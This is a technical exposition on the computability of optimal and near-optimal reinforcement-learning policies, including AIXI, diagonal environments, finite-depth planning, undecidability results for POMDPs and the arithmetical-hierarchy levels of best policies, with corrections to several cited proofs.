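Because the opponent cannot check an answer immediately, it simulates the programs for longer and longer as the game goes on. If it discovers that an earlier answer was wrong, it punishes the player in every later round. Each round requires only finite simulation, so the opponent's strategy is computable. The best response is to answer every test correctly. A computable player who did this would separate H₀ from H₁, which no program can do, so every computable player eventually gives a wrong answer that the opponent will discover.

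The construction works for every game in which some outcome gives the player more than the lowest payoff the opponent can hold them to. It fails for rock-paper-scissors, because a player who can compute the opponent's next move can win every round.

Knoblauch measures payoffs by their long-run average, as do Dargaj and Simonsen, whereas value here is a discounted sum. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, prove the corresponding result for a large class of games with discounting, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. They contrast this result with games against finite automata, machines with a fixed amount of memory. Every strategy that an automaton can follow has a best response that another automaton can follow, and a Turing machine can always find that response.

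One objection to such examples is that no sensible opponent would play this way. According to *Discounted Repeated Games Having Computable Strategies with No Computable Best Response* (2022), a strategy without a computable best response is valuable only if it belongs to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing strategy at any point in the game. This requirement matters for a theory of rational players but not here, because an environment need not pursue interests of its own.

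### A discounted example with coin flips

A simpler environment, adapted here from the same idea, lets us check the discounted case directly. The environment flips a fair coin until it lands tails, showing the agent each result. The agent then chooses action A or B. If there were n heads, the environment next runs program n on input n, one step of computation per time step. If the program halts with output 0, the agent receives a single reward of 1 only if it chose A. If the program halts with any other output, the agent receives this reward only if it chose B. All other rewards are 0.

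Each percept requires only a finite amount of computation, and the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy chooses A for every n in H₀ and B for every n in H₁, and may choose either for the remaining numbers. If a program could follow such a policy, we could separate H₀ from H₁ by giving it a history of n heads followed by a tail and reading off its choice. No program can separate these sets, so no computable policy is best, even though we can write down the environment's exact rules. Every n has positive probability, so every computable policy also falls short of the highest value at the start.

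The loss can be extremely small. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that arrives a thousand steps after a choice is worth about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁷ when the choice is made. An agent that simulates the program for a thousand steps and then guesses therefore loses almost nothing if the guess is wrong. But a program that faces its own diagonal environment earns 0 forever when it could have earned 1.

Discounting makes the loss in the coin-flip environment so small. Under long-run averages, a punishment that starts late counts as much as one that starts early. Dargaj and Simonsen cite a result by Fortnow and Whang that, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with long-run average payoffs, an opponent's strategy can be computable in polynomial time and still have no computable response that is even eventually ε-optimal.

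### Fixed lifetimes

If the agent lives for a fixed number of steps, a computable best policy exists. A program can store in a table a best action for each history after which the agent may have to act, and take an arbitrary action after the last step. With two actions, two percepts and a lifetime of ten steps, the table has 349,525 entries. This works in any environment, including the universal mixture, so the claim that no computable policy can reach the highest Legg–Hutter score holds only for agents with an endless future.

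We can know that a correct table exists without knowing which one it is. Whether one particular program halts is computable in the same sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" is correct. The example with ten steps has 2³⁴⁹'⁵²⁵ possible tables.

If the environment's probabilities and rewards are known fractions, a program can fill in the table by working backwards from the last step. Its arithmetic is exact, so it can recognise ties. For games with finitely many rounds, *Bounded rationality of restricted Turing machines* cites a 1986 result by Megiddo and Wigderson that a Turing machine can easily compute a best response to any other Turing machine. The universal mixture's probabilities are only lower semicomputable, so a program has no exact fractions to work with. When it compares two actions, the one that looks worse may later turn out to be better,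 so it cannot be sure it has filled in a row correctly. For the same reason, it cannot in general check a table that someone else supplies.

Leike and Hutter therefore treat the lifetime m as an input and ask whether one program can give the best action for every lifetime and history. Their 2015 theorem states that no program can, but in the proof for this case they require only that m be larger than the step t at which the contradiction appears. This is not enough, because a different lifetime may change the policy, and with it the diagonal environment, its weight and the step t. The 2017 version avoids the problem by assuming an endless future.

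The counting argument above for the million-step limit can fill the gap. Suppose a program p gives the best action for every lifetime. For k = 1, 2, 3, …, take the lifetime mₖ = 2^(4^k), and let μₖ be the diagonal environment for p with that lifetime. A mixture of all the μₖ with weights 2⁻ᵏ is a computable environment, so it has a positive weight c in ξ. Each μₖ therefore has weight at least wₖ = c · 2⁻ᵏ.

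After every history of zeros, deviating is worth at least wₖ, so p's expected average reward over the remaining R steps must be at least wₖ. The last wₖR/2 steps can contribute at most wₖ/2 to this average. The mixture ξ must therefore assign a probability of at least wₖ/2 to a non-zero reward before those last steps. If no such reward arrives, the probability of the history in ξ is multiplied by at most 1 − wₖ/2, and the same argument applies to the remaining wₖR/2 steps.

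When k is large, the lifetime mₖ is long enough for roughly 4ᵏ/k of these rounds. After that many rounds, the probability of the history would be about e^(−c · 2ᵏ/(2k)), far below wₖ. But μₖ alone keeps that probability at or above wₖ, so p cannot exist. Although each lifetime has a finite table of best actions, no program can produce the right table for every lifetime.

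## Programs that come within a chosen margin of the best

No program can match AIXI's score. But for any margin, however small, some program scores within that margin of AIXI, because discounting gives little weight to rewards in the distant future.

### A table of first moves

The existence proof used the fact that if two policies agree for the first k steps, their values at the empty history differ by at most Γₖ₊₁/Γ₁. Leike and Hutter quote a slightly stronger form of this *truncation lemma*, from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis, that requires the policies to agree only on histories that both can produce. The bound holds in every environment, including those that no program can simulate. No smaller bound does. If an environment gives no reward for k steps and then a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever, depending on the action at step k + 1, two policies that first differ at that step can differ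 in value by exactly Γₖ₊₁/Γ₁.

Leike and Hutter use the lemma to prove that the scores of computable policies are *dense* among the scores of all policies, meaning that for every policy π and every margin ε, some computable policy has a Legg–Hutter score within ε of π's. One such policy follows a table of π's actions for the first k steps, where k is large enough that Γₖ₊₁/Γ₁ is less than ε, and then takes one fixed action forever. As with a fixed lifetime, the table is finite, so this policy is computable even if π is not. If π is AIXI, this computable policy is ε-optimal from the start.

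The table needs only one entry for each sequence of percepts, because its own earlier entries determine the actions. With two possible percepts, that makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 1 entries. (The table of 349,525 entries in the example with a ten-step lifetime also covered histories with other actions. Without them, 1,023 entries are enough.) For a margin of 0.01, the sizes are:

| Discount factor | Steps | Entries |
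|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 127 |
| 0.9 | 44 | about 1.8 × 10¹³ |
| 0.99 | 459 | about 1.5 × 10¹³⁸ |

With a discount factor of 0.5, halving the margin adds one step and roughly doubles the size of the table. With a factor of 0.99, halving the margin adds 69 steps and multiplies the size by about 6 × 10²⁰.

The theorem applies to bad policies as well as good ones, so computable policies also come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score. Some numbers between the lowest and highest scores can still be far from the score of any policy. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which the first action leads to reward 1 forever or reward 0 forever, and they give it a weight of 0.999 in a universal mixture. Every policy then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001.

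### What a near-best score leaves open

The density theorem proves that a suitable table exists, but gives no way to find it. For the universal mixture, no general method for finding one can exist. We can show this for geometric discounting with the same counting argument that ruled out a program for every lifetime.

Suppose a program could take any margin and return a computable policy whose value at the start is within that margin of the best. Let pₙ be the policy it returns for the margin 2^(−4ⁿ), and let μₙ be the diagonal environment for pₙ, which gives reward 0 while the agent follows pₙ and reward 1 forever once it deviates. The mixture of all the μₙ with weights 2⁻ⁿ is a computable environment, so each μₙ has weight at least wₙ = c · 2⁻ⁿ in ξ, for some positive constant c.

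By the counting argument, pₙ acting in μₙ must reach a history hₜ after which following pₙ is worth at most wₙ/2. This happens within a number of steps Tₙ that grows roughly as 2ⁿ · n². Deviating at that point is worth at least wₙ/ξ(hₜ). The agent reaches hₜ with probability ξ(hₜ) in the mixture, so measured from the start, deviating there gains at least

γ^(Tₙ) · wₙ/2

For large n this is more than 2^(−4ⁿ), because 4ⁿ grows faster than 2ⁿ · n². So pₙ is not within its margin, and the supposed program cannot exist. Each single margin still has a correct table, just as each single lifetime does.

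The guarantee also applies only to value measured from the first step. After step k, the program takes the same action whatever happens. If that action gives reward 0 and the other gives reward 1, the program gets none of the remaining value, and a longer table only delays this.

The score is a weighted average over environments, so a program that earns nothing in one environment loses at most that environment's weight. With the usual weights 2^(−K(ν)), this loss is less than 0.01 for every environment whose shortest description has at least seven bits. A program earns nothing in its own diagonal environment, however close its score is to the maximum.

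### Planning in a known environment

A program can be ε-optimal at every history in a known environment if the environment's probabilities are computable and sum to 1, and the discounting is computable. It finds its actions by *finite-depth planning*, also called expectimax, which means working out the best plan for the next m steps.

For geometric discounting, let Pₘ(h) be the highest expected discounted reward over the next m steps after history h, on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Then P₀ = 0 and

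Pₘ(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ν(e | h, a) · [(1 − γ) · r + γ · Pₘ₋₁(hae)]

The program calculates this by working backwards from the end of the m steps, averaging over the possible percepts and choosing the best action at each step. It takes the first action of the plan, waits for the next percept, and then plans another m steps ahead.

Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors with equal probability. The agent can open one door once, for a reward of 1 if it finds the prize. It can first look behind the doors, which gives no reward but reveals where the prize is. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and, as in the stopping problem, we can leave out the common factor 1 − γ. Opening a door now is worth ½. At depth 1, looking seems worthless, so the agent opens a door at random.

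At depth 2, the program picks the right door for each of the two possible observations and then averages over them, so looking first is worth 0.9. If it averaged before choosing a door, it would have to use the same door for both observations, and looking first would be worth only 0.45.

Pₘ leaves out rewards after the first m steps, so it is lower than the highest achievable value by at most γᵐ. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter use this kind of truncation to show that an ε-optimal policy is computable for every environment whose probabilities sum to 1, if the discounting is computable.

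They initially assume only that the environment is lower semicomputable, but requiring the percept probabilities to sum to 1 makes it computable. If a program has lower bounds on the probabilities of all possible percepts, and these bounds add up to 0.999, then each is within 0.001 of the true probability. In the universal mixture, the probabilities sum to less than 1 by an unknown amount, so a program can't bound the error this way. For the mixture, Leike and Hutter obtain a policy that is ε-optimal at every history only as the limit of a program's guesses.

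The program must also compute the total discount weight beyond its planning depth. Leike and Hutter assume that the discount function is computable, but their truncation uses the tails Γₜ, so these must be computable too. The weights can be computable even when the tails are not. For example, suppose a search finds halting programs one by one, and step t has weight 4⁻ⁿ if the t-th program it finds has number n. Each weight can be computed by running the search, but no program can compute the sum of all the weights, because its digits would reveal which programs halt.

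The weights have a finite sum. At infinitely many steps, every program still to be found has a higher number than the one just found, and the present step carries at least ¾ of the remaining weight. At every other step, it carries at most ⅕. To choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1 at every later step, the agent must know which kind of step this is. A program that could always distinguish the two kinds would solve the halting problem, because it could identify steps after which no lower-numbered program remains to be found.

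Geometric discounting avoids this difficulty, because a program can calculate the tail directly. The main obstacle is then the amount of computation. With two actions and two percepts, planning 459 steps ahead involves about 2 × 10²⁷⁶ possible histories, so practical planners sample a small number of them. If the environment is a Markov decision process with few states, the program can treat all histories that end in the same state alike, and planning takes only polynomial time.

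### How small losses add up

An agent that replans at every step can make a slightly wrong choice each time, and the losses can add up. Suppose that at each step one action gives a reward of 0.999 and the other gives 0, and neither has any lasting effect. With a discount factor of 0.998, taking the worse action once and acting optimally afterwards lowers the agent's value by (1 − 0.998) · 0.999, or about 0.002. An agent that accepts a loss of this size at every step may always take the worse action and end up with a value of 0 instead of 0.999.

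In general, if each choice loses at most δ compared with the best action at that point, the total loss is at most

δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ)

In the example, the total loss equals this bound. For finite-depth planning with exact arithmetic, δ is at most γᵐ, because the program underestimates the value of each action by between 0 and γᵐ. The action with the highest estimate therefore cannot be worse than the best action by more than γᵐ. To guarantee a margin of 0.01 with γ = 0.99, this calculation requires

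0.99ᵐ/0.01 ≤ 0.01

The smallest depth that satisfies it is 917, about twice the 459 steps needed for the table.

That depth is enough, but a smaller one will do when rewards are never negative and the program calculates exactly. Let D be the greatest amount by which the agent's actual value can fall below Pₘ at any history. After one step, the rest of the old plan is worth Pₘ₋₁. The agent then makes a new plan that covers one more step, and its value Pₘ is at least Pₘ₋₁ because no reward is negative. Any shortfall now is therefore at most γ times the expected shortfall after the next step. This gives D ≤ γD, so D cannot be positive. The agent's value is therefore always at least Pₘ, which is within γᵐ of the best, so a depth of 459 is enough.

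No smaller depth works in every environment. Suppose the agent can either start a project that gives no reward for 458 steps and then a reward of 1 at every step, or wait and receive a tiny reward. A program that plans 458 steps ahead never counts the project's rewards, so it always waits. Starting the project at once is worth 0.99⁴⁵⁸, or about 0.01002, so if the reward for waiting is small enough, the agent loses more than 0.01.

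Small losses accumulate if the program's estimates contain rounding errors. If each action it chooses can fall short of the best m-step plan by up to η, the total loss is at most γᵐ + η/(1 − γ). For the same margin of 0.01, a depth of 528 is enough if η is at most 0.00005. For other discount schemes, the share of weight beyond the planning depth is Γₜ₊ₘ/Γₜ instead of γᵐ, so the agent may need to plan further ahead as time passes.

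Leike and Hutter's result for known environments depends on a more general theorem. In the proof of that theorem, their program estimates the highest value achievable after each action to within ε/2 and takes the action with the highest estimate. This limits the loss from a single choice, but Leike and Hutter overlook the losses that accumulate over later choices.

The example with rewards of 0.999 and 0 shows that this policy can fail. The values of the two actions, assuming perfect play afterwards, are 0.999 and about 0.997. With ε = 0.01, the program in the proof rounds its estimates to multiples of 0.005 and uses the lowest permitted ones, so both estimates become 0.995. If its rule for ties favours the worse action, the agent earns 0 forever.

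The theorem is still true, because we can repair the proof by making the program more precise at each step. At step t, the program calculates the values accurately enough that its choice loses less than ε · 2⁻ᵗ. From any step onwards, these losses add up to less than ε. The program can read t from the length of the history, so the extra precision does not raise the policy's level in the arithmetical hierarchy.

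### Planning without a useful cut-off

Finite-depth planning works because discounting limits how much the distant future matters. Without discounting, it may be impossible even to approximate the best value in a completely known environment with finitely many states.

In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, the agent cannot see the state directly and must infer what it can from its observations. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that no program can decide, for every planning problem, whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold.

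The argument adapts a known result about probabilistic finite automata, machines that read a string of letters and change state at random after each one. No program can decide in general whether such a machine accepts some string with a probability above a given threshold. The connection with planning is easiest to see for an agent that receives no observations, because its plan is a sequence of actions, which corresponds to the string.

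Madani and colleagues extend the result to partially observable processes with an infinite horizon. They show that no program can decide whether a good enough policy exists when the criterion is discounted total reward, undiscounted total reward, average reward per step, or staying out of certain states. A later journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, covers a broad class of problems in which the agent has only probabilistic information about the state and no fixed limit on the number of steps.

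They add that the corresponding approximation problems are undecidable too. If approximation means calculating the best value to within a chosen margin, that claim cannot cover discounted total reward with bounded rewards and known rational probabilities, because finite-depth planning solves that problem. With discounting, the difficulty is deciding whether the best value meets an exact threshold, for the same reason that a program cannot always detect a tie between two actions.

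For undiscounted criteria, approximation can be impossible. One such criterion is the probability of ever reaching a target state. The overview in *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) lists approximating the highest achievable probability to within a given error as undecidable. Allowing a large error does not help, because no program can tell in every case whether the highest probability is above ⅔ or below ⅓, even when one of these is guaranteed.

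A program can still search through longer and longer plans and record the best success probability found so far. This record rises towards the highest achievable probability, which is therefore lower semicomputable. But if the best plan found after a million steps succeeds with probability 0.3, a longer plan may succeed with probability 0.9. The truncation lemma would exclude this if later successes counted for less, but here a success counts the same whenever it occurs.

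According to *Revealing POMDPs*, a program can decide whether some policy for the same kind of process reaches the target with probability exactly 1. This problem is EXPTIME-complete, so the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the process. But no program can decide in general whether policies can reach the target with probability arbitrarily close to 1, or whether some policy, with probability 1, enters a set of forbidden states only finitely often.

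Like discounting, positive step costs can make the distant future matter less. If the agent must reach the target with probability 1 and every step on the way has a positive cost, long journeys have a high total cost, and a program can approximate the lowest expected cost. If some costs can be negative, a long detour may lower the total cost, and approximation becomes undecidable again.

### Objectives that a program can truncate

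The same idea applies when an agent's objective is not a sum of rewards. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) consider any bounded function that assigns a number to each infinite sequence of states and actions, and ask when an agent can learn to do nearly as well as possible by this measure.

The agent faces a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, but does not know the transition probabilities. It can try actions and return to the initial state at any time. An objective is *PAC-learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if, for any ε and δ, some algorithm finds a policy that is ε-optimal from the initial state with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples must also have a limit that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, not on the unknown probabilities.

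Yang and colleagues show that an objective is learnable in this sense if it is uniformly continuous, meaning that for every ε there is a number of steps H such that any two sequences that agree for the first H steps receive values within ε of each other. For discounted rewards, the truncation lemma gives such an H. Since the set of sequences is compact, uniform continuity is equivalent to the continuity that Wyeth and Hutter use to prove that a best policy exists.

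A suitable H exists, but a program still has to find it. Yang and colleagues prove that a program can do this if the objective is computable, meaning that a program can read a sequence and calculate the objective's value for it to any requested precision.

That program reads only finitely many symbols before it returns the value to within ε. One can therefore try H = 1, 2, 3 and so on, running the program on every sequence of length H. If any run tries to read past the end of its sequence, H is too small. The search must end, because otherwise, by the compactness argument used for policies, there would be an infinite sequence on which the program reads forever without returning a value.

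The learning algorithm then replaces the objective with one that depends only on the first H steps. It extends each history of length H by repeating one fixed state and action forever, and uses the value of the resulting sequence as a reward at step H. Each history counts as a separate state, so this is an ordinary problem with a fixed number of steps, which existing algorithms can learn to solve.

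Yang and colleagues make a small error in calculating the margin. They set both the error of the truncated objective and the loss of the learned policy to ε/2. But the truncation error enters twice, once in the value of the learned policy and once in the value of the best policy, so the total with the learned policy's loss can reach 3ε/2. Setting both quantities to ε/3 corrects this and leaves the theorem unchanged.

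The theorem covers *reward machines*, finite automata that let a reward depend on what happened earlier. In one example, an agent moves on a grid that contains fire and a goal, and the automaton tracks which of these the agent has encountered. The rewards are discounted, so a program can ignore those far in the future.

It does not cover many objectives written in linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the agent eventually reaches the goal". This example has value 1 if the agent ever reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. Both values remain possible however long the agent has gone without reaching it, so no finite H is enough. The same researchers had earlier proved that the only learnable objectives in this logic are the *finitary* ones, which can always be decided within a fixed number of steps.

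Suppose one of two actions reaches the goal with probability p at each attempt, and the other never does. Repeating the first action eventually succeeds with probability 1, however small p is. But the agent needs about 1/p attempts to find out which action this is. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every case.

One remedy is to let the goal expire, as in *geometric linear temporal logic*, a variant introduced in 2017, where a requirement such as "eventually" has a fixed probability of expiring at each step. If that probability is 0.01, anything after H steps can change the value by at most 0.99ᴴ, so 459 steps are again enough for a margin of 0.01. Yang and colleagues prove that objectives in this logic are computable and therefore learnable.

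This changes the objective. If p is one in a million, the agent reaches the goal before it expires only about once in ten thousand attempts, even if it always takes the right action. Both actions are then within the margin, so the agent no longer has to find out which is better. Other researchers translate formulas into discounted rewards, which match the original goal only as their parameters approach a limit. The original goal may not be learnable even though each version with fixed parameters is.

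Computability is sufficient for learning but not necessary. Yang and colleagues give an objective that assigns 0 to one sequence, abaabaaab and so on, with one more a before each successive b, and 1 to every other sequence. It is discontinuous at that sequence, so it is not computable. A policy that depends only on the current state gives a finite Markov chain, which produces the sequence with probability 0. Any such policy is therefore optimal, and the agent can choose one without taking any samples. Yang and colleagues argue that all policies are equally good, but this is not quite right, because their definition allows policies with memory, and an agent that can choose a or b at will could use memory to produce the sequence deliberately.

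## Computing a near-best policy in the limit

In a known environment, a planning program can stop once its remaining error is small enough. In the universal mixture, it cannot determine how large that error is, so it can only keep revising its choice of action. For each history, these revisions eventually stop if the program is computing a near-best policy, but they may go on forever if it is computing an exactly best one.

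### Counting quantifiers

The *arithmetical hierarchy* sorts yes-or-no questions by the form of their definitions. Each definition consists of quantifiers ("there is", "for every") followed by a condition that a program can check, such as whether program n halts within k steps.

| Question about program n | Definition | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Does it halt on input 0? | There is a k such that it halts within k steps | Σ⁰₁ |
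| Does it run forever on input 0? | For every k, it is still running after k steps | Π⁰₁ |
| Does it halt on only finitely many inputs? | There is an N such that for every m > N and every k, it is still running on input m after k steps | Σ⁰₂ |
| Does it halt on every input? | For every m there is a k such that it halts on input m within k steps | Π⁰₂ |
| Does it halt on all but finitely many inputs? | There is an N such that for every m > N there is a k such that it halts on input m within k steps | Σ⁰₃ |

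The subscript is the number of quantifier blocks. Σ means the first block is "there is", and Π means it is "for every". Neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind form one block, since a single number can encode a pair.

A question belongs to Δ⁰ₙ if it has both a Σ⁰ₙ definition and a Π⁰ₙ definition. A program can decide exactly the Δ⁰₁ questions. The program searches for a number that proves "yes" and one that proves "no", and one of the searches must succeed.

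The Δ⁰₂ questions are exactly the limit-computable ones, meaning those for which some program's guesses eventually settle on the right answer. For such a program, the answer is "yes" exactly when there is a stage after which every guess is "yes", which is a Σ⁰₂ definition. The answer is also "yes" exactly when every stage is followed by another "yes" guess, which is a Π⁰₂ definition. So no ordinary program can converge to the answers to a question outside Δ⁰₂.

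Conversely, if a yes-or-no question is in Δ⁰₂, then each answer can be defined in the form "there is an a that passes the test for every b". A program can list the candidates a for both answers together and test each one with b = 1, 2, 3 and so on. At every stage it guesses the answer that belongs to the first candidate that hasn't yet failed a test. Every false candidate eventually fails, so the guess settles on the answer of the first candidate that passes every test.

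Such a program is an *anytime algorithm*, meaning that one can stop it at any stage and use its current guess, but nothing indicates whether that guess is final. For the halting problem, the program guesses "no" until program n halts. No program can calculate, for every n, a waiting time after which "no" is certain to be final, because waiting that long would solve the halting problem.

Reaching a Δ⁰₃ answer takes two nested limits. The program receives two numbers, j and k. For each fixed j, its output settles as k grows, and these settled outputs settle as j grows.

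### The levels of best policies

A policy has a place in the hierarchy because we can ask, for every history h and action a, whether the policy takes a after h. Leike and Hutter work out the levels for two definitions of value. The *recursive* value, used so far, counts every reward the agent receives. The *iterative* value, Hutter's older definition, counts only rewards in histories that never end.

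| Environment | Value | Exactly best | ε-optimal at every history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable, probabilities sum to 1 | Either | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₁ |
| Lower semicomputable | Recursive | Δ⁰₃, Π⁰₂-hard | Δ⁰₂, Σ⁰₁-hard |
| Universal mixture (AIXI) | Recursive | Δ⁰₃, Σ⁰₁-hard | Δ⁰₂, Σ⁰₁-hard |
| Lower semicomputable | Iterative | Δ⁰₄, Σ⁰₃-hard | Δ⁰₃, Π⁰₂-hard |
| Universal mixture (AIXI) | Iterative | Δ⁰₄, Π⁰₂-hard | Δ⁰₃, Π⁰₂-hard |

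The Δ entries are upper bounds, so some policy of the required quality lies at that level. A policy is *hard* for a level if a program can translate every question at that level into a question about what the policy does. The hardness results are lower bounds that hold for specially constructed environments and mixtures, not for all.

In the table, exact optimality is one level higher than ε-optimality because of ties. Using the iterative value adds another level wherever the environment may end.

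### Why ties cost a level

In a known environment, a program can settle on a best action in the limit even when two actions tie. It outputs action A until B's estimated value exceeds A's by more than the remaining error. If that never happens, A is among the best actions.

In the universal mixture, action values can be computed only as limits of successive estimates, so the action with the highest estimate can keep changing forever. Suppose the estimates for actions A and B start at 0.4 and 0.3. B then rises to 0.45, A to 0.475, B to 0.4875, and so on, with each new estimate half as far from 0.5 as the previous one. Both actions are worth exactly 0.5, so either is optimal, but a program that always picks the action with the higher current estimate never settles on one.

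The Π⁰₂ entry for the recursive value comes from an environment described earlier, where the difficulty depends on the rule for ties. Moving the inseparable sets from the coin-flip environment up one level removes this dependence. Let P₀ be the set of numbers n for which program n, equipped with a halting oracle, halts on input n with output 0, and let P₁ be the set for which it halts with any other output. By the earlier argument for H₀ and H₁, no program with a halting oracle separates P₀ from P₁. Such programs can decide every Δ⁰₂ set, so no limit-computable procedure separates P₀ from P₁ either.

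P₀ and P₁ are both Σ⁰₂, so n is in P₀ exactly when some candidate passes every test in an infinite series. A program without an oracle can try the candidates in order, discarding each one when it fails a test. Let c₀(n) be the number of candidates it ever discards, which is finite exactly when n is in P₀. Define c₁(n) in the same way for P₁.

The environment shows the agent n heads followed by a tail, and the agent chooses A or B. Action A then leads to reward 1 forever with probability 1 − 1/(c₁(n) + 1), and B does so with probability 1 − 1/(c₀(n) + 1). If the count is infinite, the probability is 1. Any remaining probability is not assigned to any outcome. A program can raise its estimate of these probabilities each time it discards a candidate, so the environment is lower semicomputable. Only A succeeds with certainty if n is in P₀, and only B does if n is in P₁. Every best policy therefore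 separates P₀ from P₁, so none is limit computable, however ties are broken.

For the recursive value, Leike and Hutter's theorems do not establish the claim in their abstract that AIXI is not limit computable. They show that AIXI can be Σ⁰₁-hard, but a limit-computable policy can be Σ⁰₁-hard too. If a universal mixture produced only finitely many ties, its best policy would be limit computable, because a finite table could cover the ties and the leading action would eventually stop changing everywhere else. Leike and Hutter leave open whether such a mixture exists, though they pose the question for the iterative value.

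The claim is still true for some universal mixtures. To construct one, we average any universal mixture for an agent with two actions, A and B, with a copy in which A and B are swapped at the step after the first tail. The average is also a universal mixture, and it gives the two actions exactly equal value at that step. We then mix in the environment with P₀ and P₁ at weight ½. Its rewards do not depend on anything the agent does after choosing, so it leaves the rest of the agent's plan unchanged, and it alone determines whether A or B is better. So no best policy for the resulting universal mixture is limit computable.

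### Rewards from environments that end

The extra cost of the iterative value is easiest to see when only one sequence of percepts e₁, e₂, … is possible. Leaving out the division by the discount tail, the recursive value of a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, … is

Σₖ γₖ · rₖ · ν(e₁…eₖ | a₁…aₖ)

Each reward counts with the probability that the environment lasts until the reward arrives. The iterative value first looks at a fixed number of steps m,

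Σₖ₌₁ᵐ γₖ · rₖ · ν(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

and then lets m grow without bound. Here each reward counts with the probability that the environment lasts forever. In the perilous environment, always taking the risk has a recursive value of ⅔ with the rewards of 1 and 2 that Wyeth and Hutter use, which becomes ⅓ once the rewards are halved to fit the scale from 0 to 1. Its iterative value is 0 in either case, because the agent survives forever with probability 0.

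Leike and Hutter say this definition came from adapting how chess programs search a game tree. The definition causes no trouble in a game that is certain to continue, because the two values are then equal.

When the environment may end, the iterative value can depend on a much harder question, such as whether every search in an infinite list succeeds. Suppose an action leads to reward 1 at every step, but the environment delivers the percept for step t only after the t-th search has succeeded. If the first search to fail is number 1,000, the agent collects 999 rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, this gives nearly the full recursive value, but the iterative value is 0. The iterative value is positive only if every search succeeds. Whether they all do is a Π⁰₂ question, and a program can never confirm that they do. Even after a reward has arrived, a later search may fail and make that reward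 count for nothing.

Leike and Hutter build such an action into a universal mixture, next to an alternative that gives reward ½ forever. The two actions differ in value by a fixed amount, so even an ε-optimal policy must decide the Π⁰₂ question, which no limit-computable policy can do. With a finite lifetime, the environment needs to last only until the final step, and *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that ε-optimal policies for the iterative value are then limit computable again.

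The same difficulty arises in prediction without actions. If we remove from Solomonoff's prior every program that stops producing output, the resulting probabilities are not limit computable for a suitably chosen universal machine. Leike and Hutter prove this with programs that each print a distinctive opening, then one more symbol each time the next search in a list succeeds. A program keeps its share of the probability only if all its searches succeed.

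### A program that converges

With the recursive value, an ordinary program can approximate the highest achievable value after a history h. At stage k, it runs the first k programs that define environments for k steps each, which gives lower bounds on the probabilities in ξ. It then uses these bounds to find the best plan for the next k steps. The result is an estimate of

N(h) = V*(h) · ξ(h) · Γₜ

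This estimate never falls as k grows, because no reward is negative and so newly discovered probability and longer plans can only add expected reward. The estimates of ξ(h) and Γₜ also rise, so dividing by both gives a sequence that converges to V*(h), though not necessarily from one side. The discount weights only need to be lower semicomputable. The program doesn't need to compute the weight beyond its planning depth, because it doesn't have to report its error.

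The program can avoid endless changes of action by tolerating a small loss. It keeps its current action until another action's estimate is ahead by more than a margin δ, then switches to the action with the highest estimate. In the example with values of 0.5, a program with δ = 0.01 switches to B when B's estimate reaches 0.4875 and stays there, because A's next lead is only 0.00625.

All estimates eventually stay within δ/4 of their limits. The program can then switch actions at most once more, because that switch would select an action within δ/2 of the best, and no other action's estimate could later exceed its own by δ. The final action is worth at most δ less than the best one. If the margin δ shrinks from one step of the interaction to the next, as in the corrected proof for known environments, the total loss stays below ε after every history.

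This gives a limit-computable policy that is ε-optimal at every history in the universal mixture. Leike and Hutter reach the same result by rounding values to a grid, and they use it to build a limit-computable learning agent that explores more than AIXI does. They also note that ε may shrink towards 0 at any computable rate as the interaction continues. The policy's value then converges to the best achievable value, even if some of its choices are never exactly best.

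### No halting program can do the same

Leike and Hutter show that for some universal mixtures such a policy must be able to solve the halting problem. They define an environment ν that copies a universal mixture ξ until the agent has observed n ones followed by a zero. The agent then chooses between action A, which gives reward ½ forever, and action B, which gives reward 1 forever if program n halts. If program n doesn't halt, action B ends the environment without any reward.

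Combining ν and ξ with weights in the ratio 4 to 1 gives a new universal mixture. Because ν copies ξ up to the choice, both assign the same probability to everything the agent has seen. The agent's experience therefore doesn't change this ratio, and ν has weight 0.8 at the moment of choice.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Program n halts | at most 0.8 · ½ + 0.2 = 0.6 | at least 0.8 |
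| Program n never halts | at least 0.8 · ½ = 0.4 | at most 0.2 |

The right action is better by at least 0.2 in both cases. (Leike and Hutter do not rescale the weights to sum to 1, so their gap is ⅛.) With ε = 0.1, any policy that is ε-optimal at every history must choose B exactly when program n halts. One could then find out whether program n halts by giving the policy a history of n ones and a zero and reading off its action.

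This result depends on the choice of mixture. For an arbitrary universal mixture, Leike and Hutter prove only that no *exactly* best policy is computable. Combining their copying device with the diagonal argument gives a stronger conclusion. For any universal mixture ξ, let the environment ν copy ξ until the agent has observed n ones and a zero. After that, ν gives reward 0 as long as the agent acts as program n would, and reward 1 forever once the agent does anything else. If program n fails to return an action, ν ends.

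This ν is lower semicomputable, so it has some positive weight w in ξ, which is still w when the zero appears. If program n computes a policy, the value of following that policy then falls towards 0 as rewards of 0 accumulate, while departing from it has value at least w. In the original diagonal argument, the hostile environment and its weight depended on the program, but here a single environment works for every program, so the same w applies to all of them. Therefore, for every universal mixture, no computable policy is ε-optimal at every history when ε < w.

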